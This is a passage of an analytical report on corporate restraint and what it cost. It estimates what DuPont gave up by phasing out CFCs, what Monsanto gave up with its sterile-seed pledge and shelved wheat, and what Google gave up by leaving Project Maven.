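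CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. Dugoua cites figures from the business scholars Forest Reinhardt and Richard Vietor, who put the share at 1.7 per cent in 1985 and 2.2 per cent in 1986. The CFC division also held 2 per cent of the company's assets and employed 0.9 per cent of its staff. Newspaper reports suggest a similar revenue share for 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the market at $2.7 billion a year, and DuPont supplied about a quarter of the world's CFCs. That would give it CFC sales of around $675 million, a little over 2 per cent of its total revenue of roughly $30 billion.

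Half of that business was about 1 per cent of revenue. At the 8 per cent discount rate used earlier, a dollar of profit in 2000 was worth 40 cents in 1988. So investors would hardly have noticed the sum that the pledge put at risk. Dugoua decided against using DuPont's share price to measure the treaty's effect, because CFCs were such a small part of the company's business and it had other troubles at the time.

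Profit is less certain. CFC-11 and CFC-12, the main refrigerants and foaming agents, had not earned much since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give large customers big discounts on them. But the Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* (August 1988) quoted a chemical analyst at the brokerage Smith Barney, according to whom DuPont's profits from CFCs were 50 per cent higher in 1987 than in 1986. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, so it can explain little of the rise unless customers were already stocking up. A 50 per cent increase would also be less impressive if profits started low. Even so, the business was recovering when DuPont promised to give it up, so it was not simply dying.

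### Why a treaty suited DuPont

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont's economic interests, together with alarm over the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation, shaped the treaty. They start with the overcapacity that followed the aerosol ban. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were commodities that several companies could make, so competition held down the price. Each substitute required sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which would keep most rivals out. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell at 5 to 10 times the price of the old compounds.

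At five times the price, a company could lose four-fifths of its sales volume and still take in the same revenue. The new chemicals also cost more to produce, so its profit would not be the same, but DuPont had reason to expect better margins with fewer competitors.

Customers, however, would not pay five times as much while CFCs remained on sale. This had ended the research in the early 1980s, and DuPont could not solve the problem alone. If it had stopped making CFCs in 1982, its customers would have bought them from Allied or ICI. A worldwide cap solved the problem because buyers with growing businesses could no longer count on getting enough CFCs, which gave them a reason to switch, and European producers could not expand to take DuPont's customers. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support for the protocol depended on assurances from American officials that European producers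 would gain no advantage from it. DuPont had seen American manufacturers lose a fifth of the world market in the 1970s because of a ban confined to a few countries.

Buyers had little reason to oppose the higher prices, because coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner. They mainly wanted enough time to avoid scrapping their existing equipment.

The cap also made CFCs more valuable while they were still sold. Buyers who need a small amount of a chemical for an expensive machine will pay far more for it when governments restrict supply. Dugoua cites a 1983 estimate that holding CFC production at 1980 levels would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent, depending on the compound. The EPA projected that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion from the shortages the protocol would cause, according to the Christian Science Monitor. So DuPont could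 expect to earn more from CFCs as production fell, and then more from their replacements.

Maxwell and Briscoe had help from DuPont officials, and the flat prices they report come from American trade statistics. Their account makes sense of the whole sequence, from the cancelled research to the sudden support for a treaty. It would be weaker if DuPont had supported strict limits early or announced a phase-out before governments agreed on a treaty, but the company did neither. Even after the 1988 announcement, Glas was pressing other countries in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* to ratify the protocol quickly and start considering stronger measures.

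### DuPont's answer

DuPont maintained that it had followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, a company official, testified to Congress that "not one time that week" had anyone discussed how the decision would affect the business's finances. Heckert similarly said in the Science History Institute's *Oral history interview with Richard E. Heckert* (1994) that DuPont had decided to phase out the worst compounds three days after it received the definitive study. He added that no one company's actions would have made much difference without worldwide cooperation.

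Bedsole's testimony may be true but reveals little, because managers who had settled the commercial question in 1986 had no need to discuss it again in March 1988. Maxwell and Briscoe also show that the discussions were not purely scientific. A vice-president for external affairs argued that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not, and wanted DuPont to go first and take most of the public credit. Heckert attributed the quick decision to large spending on substitutes that began soon after scientists identified the problem. He remembered that spending as continuous, but the company had nearly stopped the work for about five years.

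The commercial case for substitutes was as good on 4 March, when Heckert refused the senators, as it was on 24 March, so it does not explain the timing of DuPont's decision. Between those dates, the Ozone Trends Panel published its findings, which removed the argument in Heckert's letter and made a faster legal phase-out much more likely. DuPont's old promise probably helped too. The company had long staked its position on evidence, and continuing would have been embarrassing once its own scientist had helped to produce that evidence. On this reading, the panel's findings prompted DuPont to stop that month, although the economics made stopping affordable.

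Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme during the negotiations, said in 1990 that the industry had backed the protocol because patents no longer protected CFCs and companies wanted to sell newer, more profitable compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had not influenced them. The dates support the officials. Manufacturers had been selling CFCs since about 1930, and an American patent then lasted 17 years, so the basic patents had expired decades before DuPont changed its mind in 1986. Tolba was right, though, that without patent protection CFCs had thin margins, which gave manufacturers less reason to defend the business.

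### Whether the substitutes were ready

In a popular account, DuPont already had replacements waiting and supported the treaty to sell them. European producers suspected this at the time. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. If this account were right, DuPont would have given up almost nothing.

Dugoua tested it by counting patents and scientific papers. She listed 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, 12 of them from a December 1988 scientific review, and searched American patents and a large collection of journals for every name chemists used for them. Counts can rise for reasons unrelated to ozone, such as a general boom in chemical research, so she compared them with counts for hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have similar industrial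 uses but no connection with ozone. She chose the 28 pollutants whose counts had followed the trend closest to that of the substitutes before 1987. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group's counts from the change in the substitutes' counts.

Before the Montreal Protocol, the average CFC substitute received only 5.4 patents a year, with no upward trend. Between 1988 and 1992 it gained about 21 extra patents a year relative to the comparison group, an increase of nearly 400 per cent. Scientific papers rose by more than 500 per cent. The increase became statistically clear in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for papers.

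The true effect may be smaller, because four in ten of the patents named more than one molecule and the first method counted some of them several times. When Dugoua treated all 14 molecules as a single subject and compared it with a weighted mixture of pollutants that matched its earlier history, patents still rose by about 135 per cent and papers by about 180 per cent.

She also considered whether companies had invented the replacements earlier and kept them secret. Several firms were working on the same molecules, so once the treaty created a market, any firm with a finished invention would have hurried to patent it before a rival did. Applications should therefore have surged in the last months of 1987, but they rose gradually. Most of DuPont and Allied's patents date from after 1989. Both companies did file a few in the weeks after Montreal that later inventors cited heavily, so they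 probably had a head start.

The study cannot separate the treaty's effect from that of other events around the same time. The Ozone Trends Panel report and DuPont's announcement both came in March 1988, about six months after the signing, and either could have persuaded other firms to start work. To test whether public opinion was responsible, Dugoua looked at six substitutes that had no uses visible to consumers. Patents on these also rose sharply, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation but does not rule out the influence of DuPont's decision on its competitors. This uncertainty hardly matters for judging what DuPont knew in 1988, because most of the work came later under any of these explanations.

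Newspaper reports from 1988 support her account. DuPont's main hope for refrigerators and car air conditioners was HFC-134a, a compound that contains no chlorine. The Los Angeles Times reported that DuPont and Allied-Signal expected safety tests on their replacements to take at least five years. Steed was optimistic but would not guarantee success, because a slight change in one of these molecules could greatly change its toxicity. DuPont had just tested a promising replacement for a solvent used in electronics and found it highly toxic to laboratory animals. In 1986 the company had thought substitutes were about five years away, and eighteen months later they were still at least five years away.

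Chemists had known of many of the replacement compounds since the 1930s, and HCFC-22 was already sold in large quantities, although DuPont acknowledged that it could replace CFC-12 only in redesigned equipment. Companies still lacked proof that the compounds were safe, a cheap way to make them, and machines that could use them. Because DuPont was relying on a product still in development, its profit from replacements enters the net-cost formula as an expected value, and there was a real chance that it would earn nothing. The condition in the 1988 pledge protected the company against that risk, and the long timetable gave it time for testing.

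An influential theory by the economist Scott Barrett holds that countries sign environmental agreements only when compliance is cheap. Dugoua argues that the signatories of the Montreal Protocol *expected* its costs to be low, and that companies had to spend years on research before those costs fell. Their progress then allowed governments to agree stricter targets in 1990 and 1992. DuPont's own commitments also became stricter, from supporting a cap in 1986 to a 50 per cent cut in 1987 and a complete phase-out in 1988.

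### Where the plan failed

In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. In October 1991 the company announced that it would stop by 1996, and that it would end production of halons, related chemicals that firefighters use, by 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* attributed the change to new findings by the United Nations and the World Meteorological Organization that ozone was disappearing faster than expected. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont's executives encouraged the EPA to speed up its timetable that year. By then the company was investing heavily in replacements, and an earlier ban would bring customers to them sooner.

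President George H. W. Bush later moved the American deadline up to the end of 1995. DuPont never returned to the business, but that is not evidence of restraint, because the law soon made a return impossible. In a 1992 advertisement, which Greenpeace quotes, the company had also promised only to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible in the United States and other developed countries.

The replacement business disappointed DuPont in several ways. The most profitable part of its remaining CFC trade was CFC-113, which electronics companies used to clean circuit boards, and sales had been growing fast. DuPont expected to sell these customers a substitute that they could use in the same equipment, but the compound it had been testing failed and it had nothing else ready. The companies did not wait. They switched to water-based cleaning or to manufacturing processes that needed no cleaning, and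 so no longer needed a chemical supplier. The environmental manager of one large electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that a ban was clearly coming and that the firm preferred to move at its own pace.

Demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12 also fell faster than DuPont had planned, as makers of foam and aerosols moved away from the whole family of compounds. Congress then taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs, which reduced the gain the cap had created.

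HCFCs faced the largest threat. DuPont had planned to use them to meet as much as 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs, but environmental groups objected that they still destroyed ozone. Bedsole urged Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon replace CFCs in every use, and the company warned that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes. In 1990 Congress limited HCFCs anyway and scheduled a ban on HCFC-22. A year later DuPont accepted that governments should regulate the most damaging HCFCs. HFC-134a did not harm ozone, and carmakers adopted it quickly, but it turned out to be a more powerful greenhouse gas, pound for pound, than carbon dioxide.

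These setbacks came after DuPont's 1988 decision, so they do not change what it expected to gain. But they show that the expected profit was riskier than it looked from the projected prices, and that regulation, which had created the market for substitutes, could also close it. Looking back in 1994, Heckert was proud of the new chemicals but did not know whether DuPont would be happy with the business in ten or twenty years.

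## Giving up a product not yet on sale: Monsanto and sterile seed

In October 1999, Monsanto pledged not to sell sterile seed, a product that nobody had finished developing and whose patent Monsanto did not own. DuPont, by contrast, gave up a product it had sold for more than half a century. A company that halts a product before launch loses no current sales, so the cost is the profit it might have earned later.

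### How the seed would have worked

Cotton, soybeans and wheat breed true, so a farmer can keep part of the harvest and sow it the following year. A company that sells improved seed for these crops may make only one sale to each farm. Maize carries less of this risk because most commercial maize is a hybrid whose offspring yield poorly, so farmers buy new seed every year.

Sterile seed would have brought the same repeat sales to other crops. In March 1998, the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, the leading American cotton-seed company, patented a method of producing it that uses three added genes. The first makes a poison that kills the embryo inside a seed, but a stretch of DNA in front keeps that gene from working. The second makes an enzyme that cuts out that stretch. The third makes a protein that keeps the second gene switched off.

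With all three genes in place, the company could multiply its seed for any number of generations. Just before sale it would soak the seed in tetracycline, an antibiotic that disables the protein from the third gene. The seed would then make the enzyme, which would cut out the blocking DNA. Because the poison gene turns on only late in a seed's development, the farmer's crop would give a full harvest, but none of its seed would germinate. RAFI, a campaign group that later renamed itself the ETC Group, called the method "Terminator", and newspapers adopted the name.

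The industry's term, genetic use restriction technology, also covers a milder version, which would leave the harvested seed fertile and turn off only the trait the company had added, such as resistance to a weedkiller. A farmer could replant the harvest but would get an ordinary crop. Monsanto distinguished between the two versions in its pledge.

### Why the protests fell on Monsanto

In May 1998, two months after the patent, Monsanto bid for Delta and Pine Land. Other companies were also interested in sterile seed. RAFI's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) counted at least 31 patents with claims about seed sterility, held by more than a dozen companies and public institutes. But Monsanto was the most prominent of them because it already sold modified crops on a huge scale and Europeans already distrusted it.

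Opponents were mainly concerned about poor countries. According to Halweil's *Monsanto drops the terminator*, about 80 per cent of farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America depend on saved seed. Many could not afford to buy seed every year.

In April 1999 Monsanto committed not to sell any gene-protection system until an independent review had finished and the company had responded to the issues it raised. In June Gordon Conway, an agricultural ecologist and president of the Rockefeller Foundation, spoke to Monsanto's board. Rockefeller had put more than $100 million into public research on modified crops, and Vidal (1999) reported in the *Guardian* that Monsanto had expected a friendly speech. Conway instead told the directors that the possible harm to farmers in the developing world outweighed any benefit from protecting the technology.

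He did not ask Monsanto to abandon genetic engineering. The abstract of his address, *Genetically Modified Crops*, describes biotechnology as an essential partner in feeding a growing population. He wanted the company to disavow sterile seed, label its products, donate useful technologies to developing countries, and rely there on plant variety protection, a weaker right than a patent. The foundation released its demands to the press within hours of the speech.

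Vidal found that in July Monsanto still had no intention of backing down on sterile seed. That summer AstraZeneca, a British rival, said it would not sell its own seed-sterility technology. Supermarkets in Europe were rejecting genetically modified food, and American maize exports to the European Union had reportedly fallen by 96 per cent in a year. In May and again in September, Deutsche Bank advised investors to sell Monsanto shares.

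On 4 October, Shapiro (1999) told Conway in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* that Monsanto was publicly committing "not to commercialize sterile seed technologies". Unlike the April promise, this one had no condition or end date, but it covered only sales. Vidal reported that Monsanto would stop researching the technology, but the letter contains no such promise.

Shapiro also kept open the option of protecting Monsanto's genes without making seed sterile. The company held patents on ways of doing this and had studied one that would inactivate only the added trait. He wrote that Monsanto was not spending money on these methods but did "not rule out their future development and use". Only the April commitment applied to them. By 2006 Monsanto was again studying trait switching as a possible product, according to letters from its British spokesman that ETC Group (2006) published.

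### What the pledge cost

Sterile seed was not yet on sale, so it contributed nothing to Monsanto's revenue or profit. Shapiro called its usefulness "speculative" and said any launch was at least five years away. He had reason to play it down, because investors would mind less about losing a doubtful product. But Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, also judged its commercial potential uncertain.

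Sterile seed could have been a large product line for Monsanto only in expected growth, which can be valued in the same way as a drug still in development. Suppose, generously, that it would have earned the company an extra $200 million a year, about a fifth of its earnings at the time, for 15 years beginning in the sixth year. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, those earnings would have been worth about $1.17 billion in 1999. With a one in ten chance of success, they would have been worth $117 million, which would barely cover development. Bayer's *Genetically Modified Crops* (2023) puts the cost of bringing one modified trait to market at $115 million. With an even chance, they would have been worth about $580 million before development costs.

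Monsanto had roughly 600 million shares trading at $47 in the spring of 1999, so the company was worth about $28 billion. Even the higher estimate is 2 per cent of that.

Monsanto's stock market losses were much larger than the cost of the pledge. Its shares had fallen by 35 per cent in a year when Wall Street as a whole rose by 30 per cent. Sterile seed can explain only part of the fall, since European shoppers objected to genetically modified food of every kind, and nobody can say how much of the lost value the pledge could recover. But on the figures above, a lasting rise of 2 per cent in the share price would have covered its cost.

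Monsanto was also looking for a merger partner, and Graham argues that the dispute could deter foreign companies. Any buyer would have taken on the controversy too. In December 1999, eleven weeks after the letter, Monsanto agreed to merge with the drug company Pharmacia & Upjohn. The timing fits Graham's argument but does not prove it, because the companies had many other reasons to merge.

Graham nevertheless thinks Conway's rebuke influenced the decision more than the share price or the suitors did. Rockefeller had its own reason to intervene, because the uproar endangered its modified rice programme. Monsanto could not dismiss the objection as hostility to the science, because it came from an institution that wanted crop biotechnology to succeed. *No terminator gene* (Kaiser, 1999) reports that analysts at the time thought the company was wise to retreat.

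The two-year test is of little use here because Monsanto could have continued for two years without legal penalty but could not have sold any sterile seed in that time. A fairer test would extend to the earliest possible launch, around 2004 or 2005. By then, governments had closed much of the market.

### What held the pledge in place

In December 1999 Monsanto also dropped its bid for Delta and Pine Land. ETC Group's *Monsanto Promotes Terminator Seed Technology* (2003) attributed much of the collapse to the seed dispute, though the immediate obstacle was the US Justice Department's competition review. Monsanto therefore had no rights to the main patent for the next seven years, so keeping its promise during that time took no effort.

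Monsanto's rivals had made no such promise. The Department of Agriculture licensed the technology to Delta and Pine Land in 2001, and RAFI's *USDA says yes to Terminator* (2001) noted that no other company had publicly said it intended to sell sterile seed. ETC Group's *Sterile Harvest* (2002) reported new sterility patents for DuPont and for Syngenta, which had absorbed AstraZeneca's crop business. Yet none of these companies brought a sterile seed to market, so something other than Monsanto's pledge was stopping them.

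One likely cause is international pressure. In May 2000 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, recommended that governments not approve such products for field tests until adequate scientific data could justify them, and set a similar condition for commercial use. The recommendation was not a ban, and the United States has never joined the treaty. RAFI (2000) complained that the parties had ignored most of the world's nations, which wanted the technology banned. The parties reaffirmed the recommendation in 2002, and companies have had to take it into account since.

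National laws had more force. India and Zimbabwe had effectively banned the technology by the time of Shapiro's letter. Brazil prohibited even research on it. A proposal to relax that rule would have applied to pharmaceutical plants, not food crops, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Terminator seeds will not usher in an agricultural judgment day* (2013). Brazil and India together had 37 per cent of the world's area of modified crops in 2022, according to Bayer. A company that developed sterile seed would have lost those markets whatever it had promised.

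In 2003 a Monsanto employee, Roger Krueger, co-wrote a seed-industry paper arguing that these technologies could benefit farmers of every size. Monsanto's 2005 *Pledge Report* described the 1999 commitment as a promise not to sell sterile seed "in food crops", a limit that is not in Shapiro's letter. When campaigners objected in February 2006, Monsanto's British office first repeated the phrase. Two days later it wrote that the pledge covered all of Monsanto's agricultural crops, and the director of public policy in St Louis apologised for the confusion and promised to remove the words.

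The qualification mattered because Delta and Pine Land's business was cotton, which is not mainly a food crop. Monsanto made a second bid for the company in August 2006 and completed the purchase in 2007, this time gaining the patent. Its public statements, as quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What's the controversy over 'terminator' seeds?*, then again limited the pledge to "food crops", so the wording was narrower just as the pledge began to constrain the company. Monsanto still did not sell sterile cotton, and Genetic Literacy Project notes that the American patent expired in 2015.

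Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. Bayer's *Our Bioethical Principles*, as they stood in June 2025, include an unconditional promise not to make heritable changes to human genes. For crops, they include only a general rule that Bayer will use gene technologies after a risk assessment and if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. They do not mention sterile seed, and the subject is also missing from the formal positions that Bayer listed in *Our Principles and Positions on Political Engagement* in August 2026, which cover subjects such as deforestation and insect decline. Bayer may consider itself bound by Monsanto's promise on sterile seed, but these documents contain little that anyone could cite to hold it to that promise.

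Bayer has less need of sterile-seed technology than Monsanto seemed to have in 1998, because contracts and patents already do much to stop farmers from replanting seed. Vermont Law and Graduate School's *Seeds for Rent* (2025) explains that large seed companies require farmers to sign an agreement before they get the seed. The companies can sue those who replant it. Bayer's *Technology Protection* gives Canadian farmers a telephone number they can call to report saved seed anonymously. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Monsanto against Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer who had grown soybeans from patented seed without paying. Bayer says it will not enforce its rights against smallholders who save seed for private, non-commercial use, which meets part of Conway's objection.

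### The wheat that Monsanto shelved

Monsanto's next well-known retreat involved a product much closer to sale. Roundup Ready wheat survived Roundup, the company's weedkiller, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Technical development began in 1997. Six years of field trials suggested yield gains of 5 to 15 per cent, and Monsanto had applied for approval in the United States and Canada. People in the wheat trade expected a launch around 2006, according to the *New York Times* report in GMWatch's *Monsanto's share price hammered / US and global coverage* (2004).

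On 10 May 2004 Monsanto deferred its modified wheat until other modified wheat traits were ready, which it expected to take four to eight years. Monsanto (2004) put its spending on wheat that fiscal year at less than $5 million, under 1 per cent of its $500 million research budget. At that rate, its spending since 1997 would have totalled less than $35 million. The expected market was also shrinking. Since 1997 the area under spring wheat, the type Monsanto had modified, had fallen by nearly 25 per cent in the United States and Canada, and by more among the farmers most likely to pay for better weed control.

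Farmers who grew other modified crops were among the main objectors. Buyers in Europe, Japan and elsewhere had said they would not buy modified wheat, and some threatened to stop buying American wheat altogether, because nobody could keep the two kinds apart. The Canadian Wheat Board, which sold the prairie crop abroad, warned that no system existed to keep mixing to levels customers would accept. A farmer who never planted the new wheat could therefore lose export sales because a neighbour grew it.

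Environmental groups and organic farmers campaigned against the wheat as well, and Saskatchewan's organic growers went to court. In The Western Producer's *Monsanto shelves GM wheat* (2004), a Monsanto spokeswoman said that the lack of support from farm groups had played a role but activist pressure had not. That is plausible, since Monsanto's customers were farmers, not activists. But activists may have influenced the decision indirectly, because the foreign buyers were worried about their own consumers, whose opinions activists had spent years trying to change.

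Monsanto also had other crops to sell to the same farms. Its executive vice-president, Carl Casale, pointed out that growers were already planting modified maize, soybeans and canola on land that had once grown wheat. Part of the demand for Roundup-resistant wheat could move to Monsanto's other Roundup-resistant crops.

Investors seem to have seen the decision as a small loss. Monsanto's shares fell $1.01 to $31.98 that day, about 3 per cent, while the American market fell about 1 per cent. Monsanto left its profit forecasts unchanged, but these ran only to 2006, too early for the wheat to have contributed much.

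It is doubtful that Monsanto's halt on modified wheat counts as restraint. A voluntary halt has to answer an objection other than poor sales, and here the objection was that the harvest would not sell. Casale blamed falling acreage, while farm groups called that a smokescreen for consumer resistance. On either account, Monsanto stopped because it expected too few buyers. It did not give up on wheat, either. In 2009 it bought WestBred, an American wheat breeder, and The Irish Times' *Bayer's ambitions boosted by relaxation of EU gene-edited crop rules* (2026) reports that Bayer sees opportunities in modified wheat as Europe loosens its rules. But wheat was still missing in January 2026 from Bayer's *Transparency Frequently Asked Questions*, which listed canola, maize, cotton, soybeans and squash as the crops in which the company sells modified traits.

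### Whether an unsold product is cheap to give up

There are strong reasons to think a product is easier to give up before it goes on sale. It has no customers to disappoint, no factory town to defend it and no division head whose bonus depends on it. Most products in development would have failed anyway. Stopping early also saves the remaining development cost, and a modified crop takes about 16.5 years to reach the market. The company usually keeps the patents, so it can resume development later.

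For the same reasons, halts before launch are weak evidence about a company's character. Companies drop research projects every year, and outsiders can seldom tell a principled decision from a routine one. Monsanto's 1999 pledge stands out because it was public, unconditional, and made in response to a moral objection.

However, a young technology may be worth more than everything the company now sells. Sterile seed could have been extraordinarily profitable because its sterility would have kept protecting it after the patent expired. Rosenblat (2018), in *Is Genetic Use Restriction Technology (GURT) a Viable Alternative*, concluded that the technology protects modified seed better than patents alone and called the result an "endless technological monopoly". Campaigners had feared such a monopoly. If they were right about the technology's power, Monsanto may have given up one of the most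 valuable assets in farming.

The size of the market suggests that Monsanto gave up little revenue by halting sterile seed. Bayer's report values worldwide sales of modified seed at $23.8 billion in 2022. Maize accounted for about 52 per cent of that, but farmers already buy new hybrid maize seed each year. Soybeans and cotton, where sterility would have made a difference, accounted for 43 per cent, or about $10 billion. If sterility had raised those sales by a tenth, all the seed companies together would have gained $1 billion a year in revenue. That is small beside Monsanto's sales of $14.6 billion in 2017, when it was the world's largest seed company, according to Auburn University's *Bayer Rounds Up Monsanto*.

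These figures come from long after the decision. In 1999 Monsanto's managers did not know how well courts would enforce their contracts or how many countries would allow modified crops, but they knew that modified crops were their main hope of growth. Shapiro had been telling shareholders to expect a 300 per cent expansion in two years, to 183 million acres. Sterile seed was a way of collecting more money from that business, but the quarrel over it was putting the business at risk.

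The objection is stronger when a product is nearly ready and customers want it. As with the drugs described earlier, the cost of stopping rises steeply as launch approaches. Sterile seed was at least five years from sale and the wheat had too few willing buyers, so neither halt cost Monsanto much. A company that holds back a finished product that customers want, as some AI developers have done with their models, may give up far more.

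## A small contract and a protesting workforce: Google and Project Maven

In June 2018 Google told staff that it would let its Project Maven contract lapse, although the Pentagon was increasing its spending on the project. Monsanto, by contrast, had shelved its wheat because too few people would buy the harvest. No law required Google to leave, and none was expected. The pressure came mostly from its own employees.

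### Labelling drone footage

The US Defense Department started Maven in April 2017. Its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and it wanted software to identify what the footage showed. Kate Conger, who covered the story for Gizmodo, told PBS News Hour that Google's part was to label a car as a car, a building as a building and a person as a person. According to an internal Google timeline, the work started with detection, classification and limited tracking of certain objects, and the team was considering harder problems its military customers had raised.

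According to Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, Google maintained that the software only flagged images for a human to review, that its uses were "non-offensive" and that the images were unclassified. Some employees thought the company should do no military work. Others objected to this use in particular because they foresaw computers deciding whether to carry out strikes.

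Google won the work in September 2017 after a five-month contest against Amazon and other large technology companies. It held the contract through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, on terms that barred press releases without mutual consent. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes company emails from that month, in which Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist of Google's cloud business, warned that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, from the defence sales team, replied in effect that the news would leak anyway and that Google had better release it on its own terms, but Google kept quiet.

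### From disclosure to pledge

Gizmodo and The Intercept disclosed the contract in March 2018. In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". By mid-May about a dozen people were leaving over Maven. More than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition.

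On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would stop working on Maven in March 2019. The Intercept reported that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. The signers had wanted the work to end immediately, but it continued for another nine months.

Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

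This was much narrower than the policy the staff had asked for, and it might not have excluded Maven. Software that labels a lorry is not itself a weapon, and Google had been calling the project non-offensive since March. Google's own reviewers would judge whether a contract complied, much as DuPont had judged for itself whether there was the "reputable evidence" on which it had promised to act.

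### Three values for one contract

Greene told a staff meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Black wrote in an email that Google would receive $15 million over 18 months, out of a total deal of $25 million to $30 million, and expected the budget to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. Nobody has publicly reconciled the $9 million and $15 million figures.

The table compares each with the 2018 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and of its cloud division, as reported in Alphabet (2020). It counts the two lower figures as if Google had received all the money in 2018, which overstates them slightly.

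| Value | Share of Alphabet's revenue ($136.8bn) | Share of Google Cloud's revenue ($5.8bn) |
|---|---|---|
| $9m, told to staff | 0.007% | 0.15% |
| $15m, in the emails | 0.011% | 0.26% |
| $250m a year, hoped for | 0.18% | 4.3% |

Alphabet took in about $15.6 million an hour that year, so the whole contract, as Black described it, was worth slightly less than an hour's revenue.

Google finished the contract, so it gave up the renewal and whatever might have followed. The $250 million is therefore a better starting point than either of the lower figures, but it is probably too high. Black wrote that "spend is budgeted" at that level, which reads more naturally as the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme than as Google's income from it. Google was getting half to three-fifths of the first deal. The same share of $250 million would be $125 million to $150 million a year, and rivals would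 have competed for it at every renewal.

Even the full $250 million a year would have made little difference to Alphabet. If that revenue had earned a 20 per cent margin, roughly Alphabet's operating margin in 2018, ten years of profit would have been worth about $335 million at the 8 per cent discount rate used earlier. That is about 1 per cent of Alphabet's net income for one year. Maven was peripheral to Alphabet on all three measures. It mattered more to the cloud division, which was growing by 44 per cent a year, because $250 million would have been a respectable addition to its revenue.

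The sales team also saw the contract as a way to win larger ones. Black described it as "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud. She added that the department was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

### The cloud contract Google did not bid for

That plan became the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, or JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years to a single supplier. At $1 billion a year, the contract would have equalled 0.7 per cent of Alphabet's 2018 revenue and 17 per cent of Google Cloud's. Google withdrew in October 2018, four months after the Maven announcement and a few days before bids were due.

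Google gave two reasons for withdrawing from the bidding for the Pentagon's cloud-computing contract, which The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race* quotes. Google could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. According to Firstpost, Google was cleared to handle government data at the "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances. Google also said it would have bid for portions of the contract if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers.

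The ethical reason may have been sincere, since a company supplying only portions of the system could have kept its software away from weapons, which a supplier of the whole system could not have done. But the practical reason would probably have been enough by itself. Competitors already believed that Amazon had an advantage because it had run the CIA's cloud for years. If Google had a one in ten chance of winning and would have earned the same 20 per cent margin, the bid was worth about $130 million before the cost of preparing it. Leaving Maven may also have slowed the certification that Google lacked in October, although no published account shows that it did.

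The loss was temporary. Black said that Google was pursuing other Pentagon contracts open to several cloud suppliers (Edwards, 2018). Microsoft won JEDI in 2019, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon. In December 2022, Google was one of four companies to share the replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion.

### How staff made a small contract expensive

The dozen resignations cannot have hurt Google much. Alphabet had 98,771 employees at the end of 2018 (Alphabet, 2019), and the signers of the April letter were equal to about 4 per cent of that number. Management had to worry about how many more employees would leave, and which ones.

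Specialists in machine learning were scarce, and any of Google's rivals would have hired them. Google also used many of their skills in search and in advertising, which brought in 85 per cent of Alphabet's revenue. An engineer who quit over Project Maven therefore took skills the main business needed. Recruitment was also at risk, because some of the academics who signed the outside petition taught the students Google hoped to hire.

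Alphabet made about $266,000 in operating profit per employee in 2018. At that average, the $50 million a year that Maven might have earned on the most generous assumptions equals the profit from about 190 employees, fewer than one in twenty of the signers. The comparison is crude, because Google could have replaced most people who left, and signing a letter is much easier than resigning. But the people with the best offers elsewhere can leave most easily, and they tend to be worth more to the company than the average employee. Since the likely profit from Maven was well below $50 million, losing a few dozen of them could have cost Google more than the contract was worth.

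By the net-cost formula, Google gave up a small profit and avoided losses that were uncertain but plausibly larger, so it may well have gained by halting. The two-year test gives a similar answer. Google was legally free to renew in 2019, but part of its workforce would have been protesting the decision.

This account of Google's motives is an inference from the order of events, because the company declined to comment on the June announcement. The leaked emails support it in one respect, since Conger found that they dealt much more with how the public would see the project than with whether the work was right. Li wanted to protect the image of "Humanistic AI" that she and Greene had been building for the cloud business. Executives already anxious about reputation would have taken a staff petition in the newspapers seriously.

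### Who took over Maven

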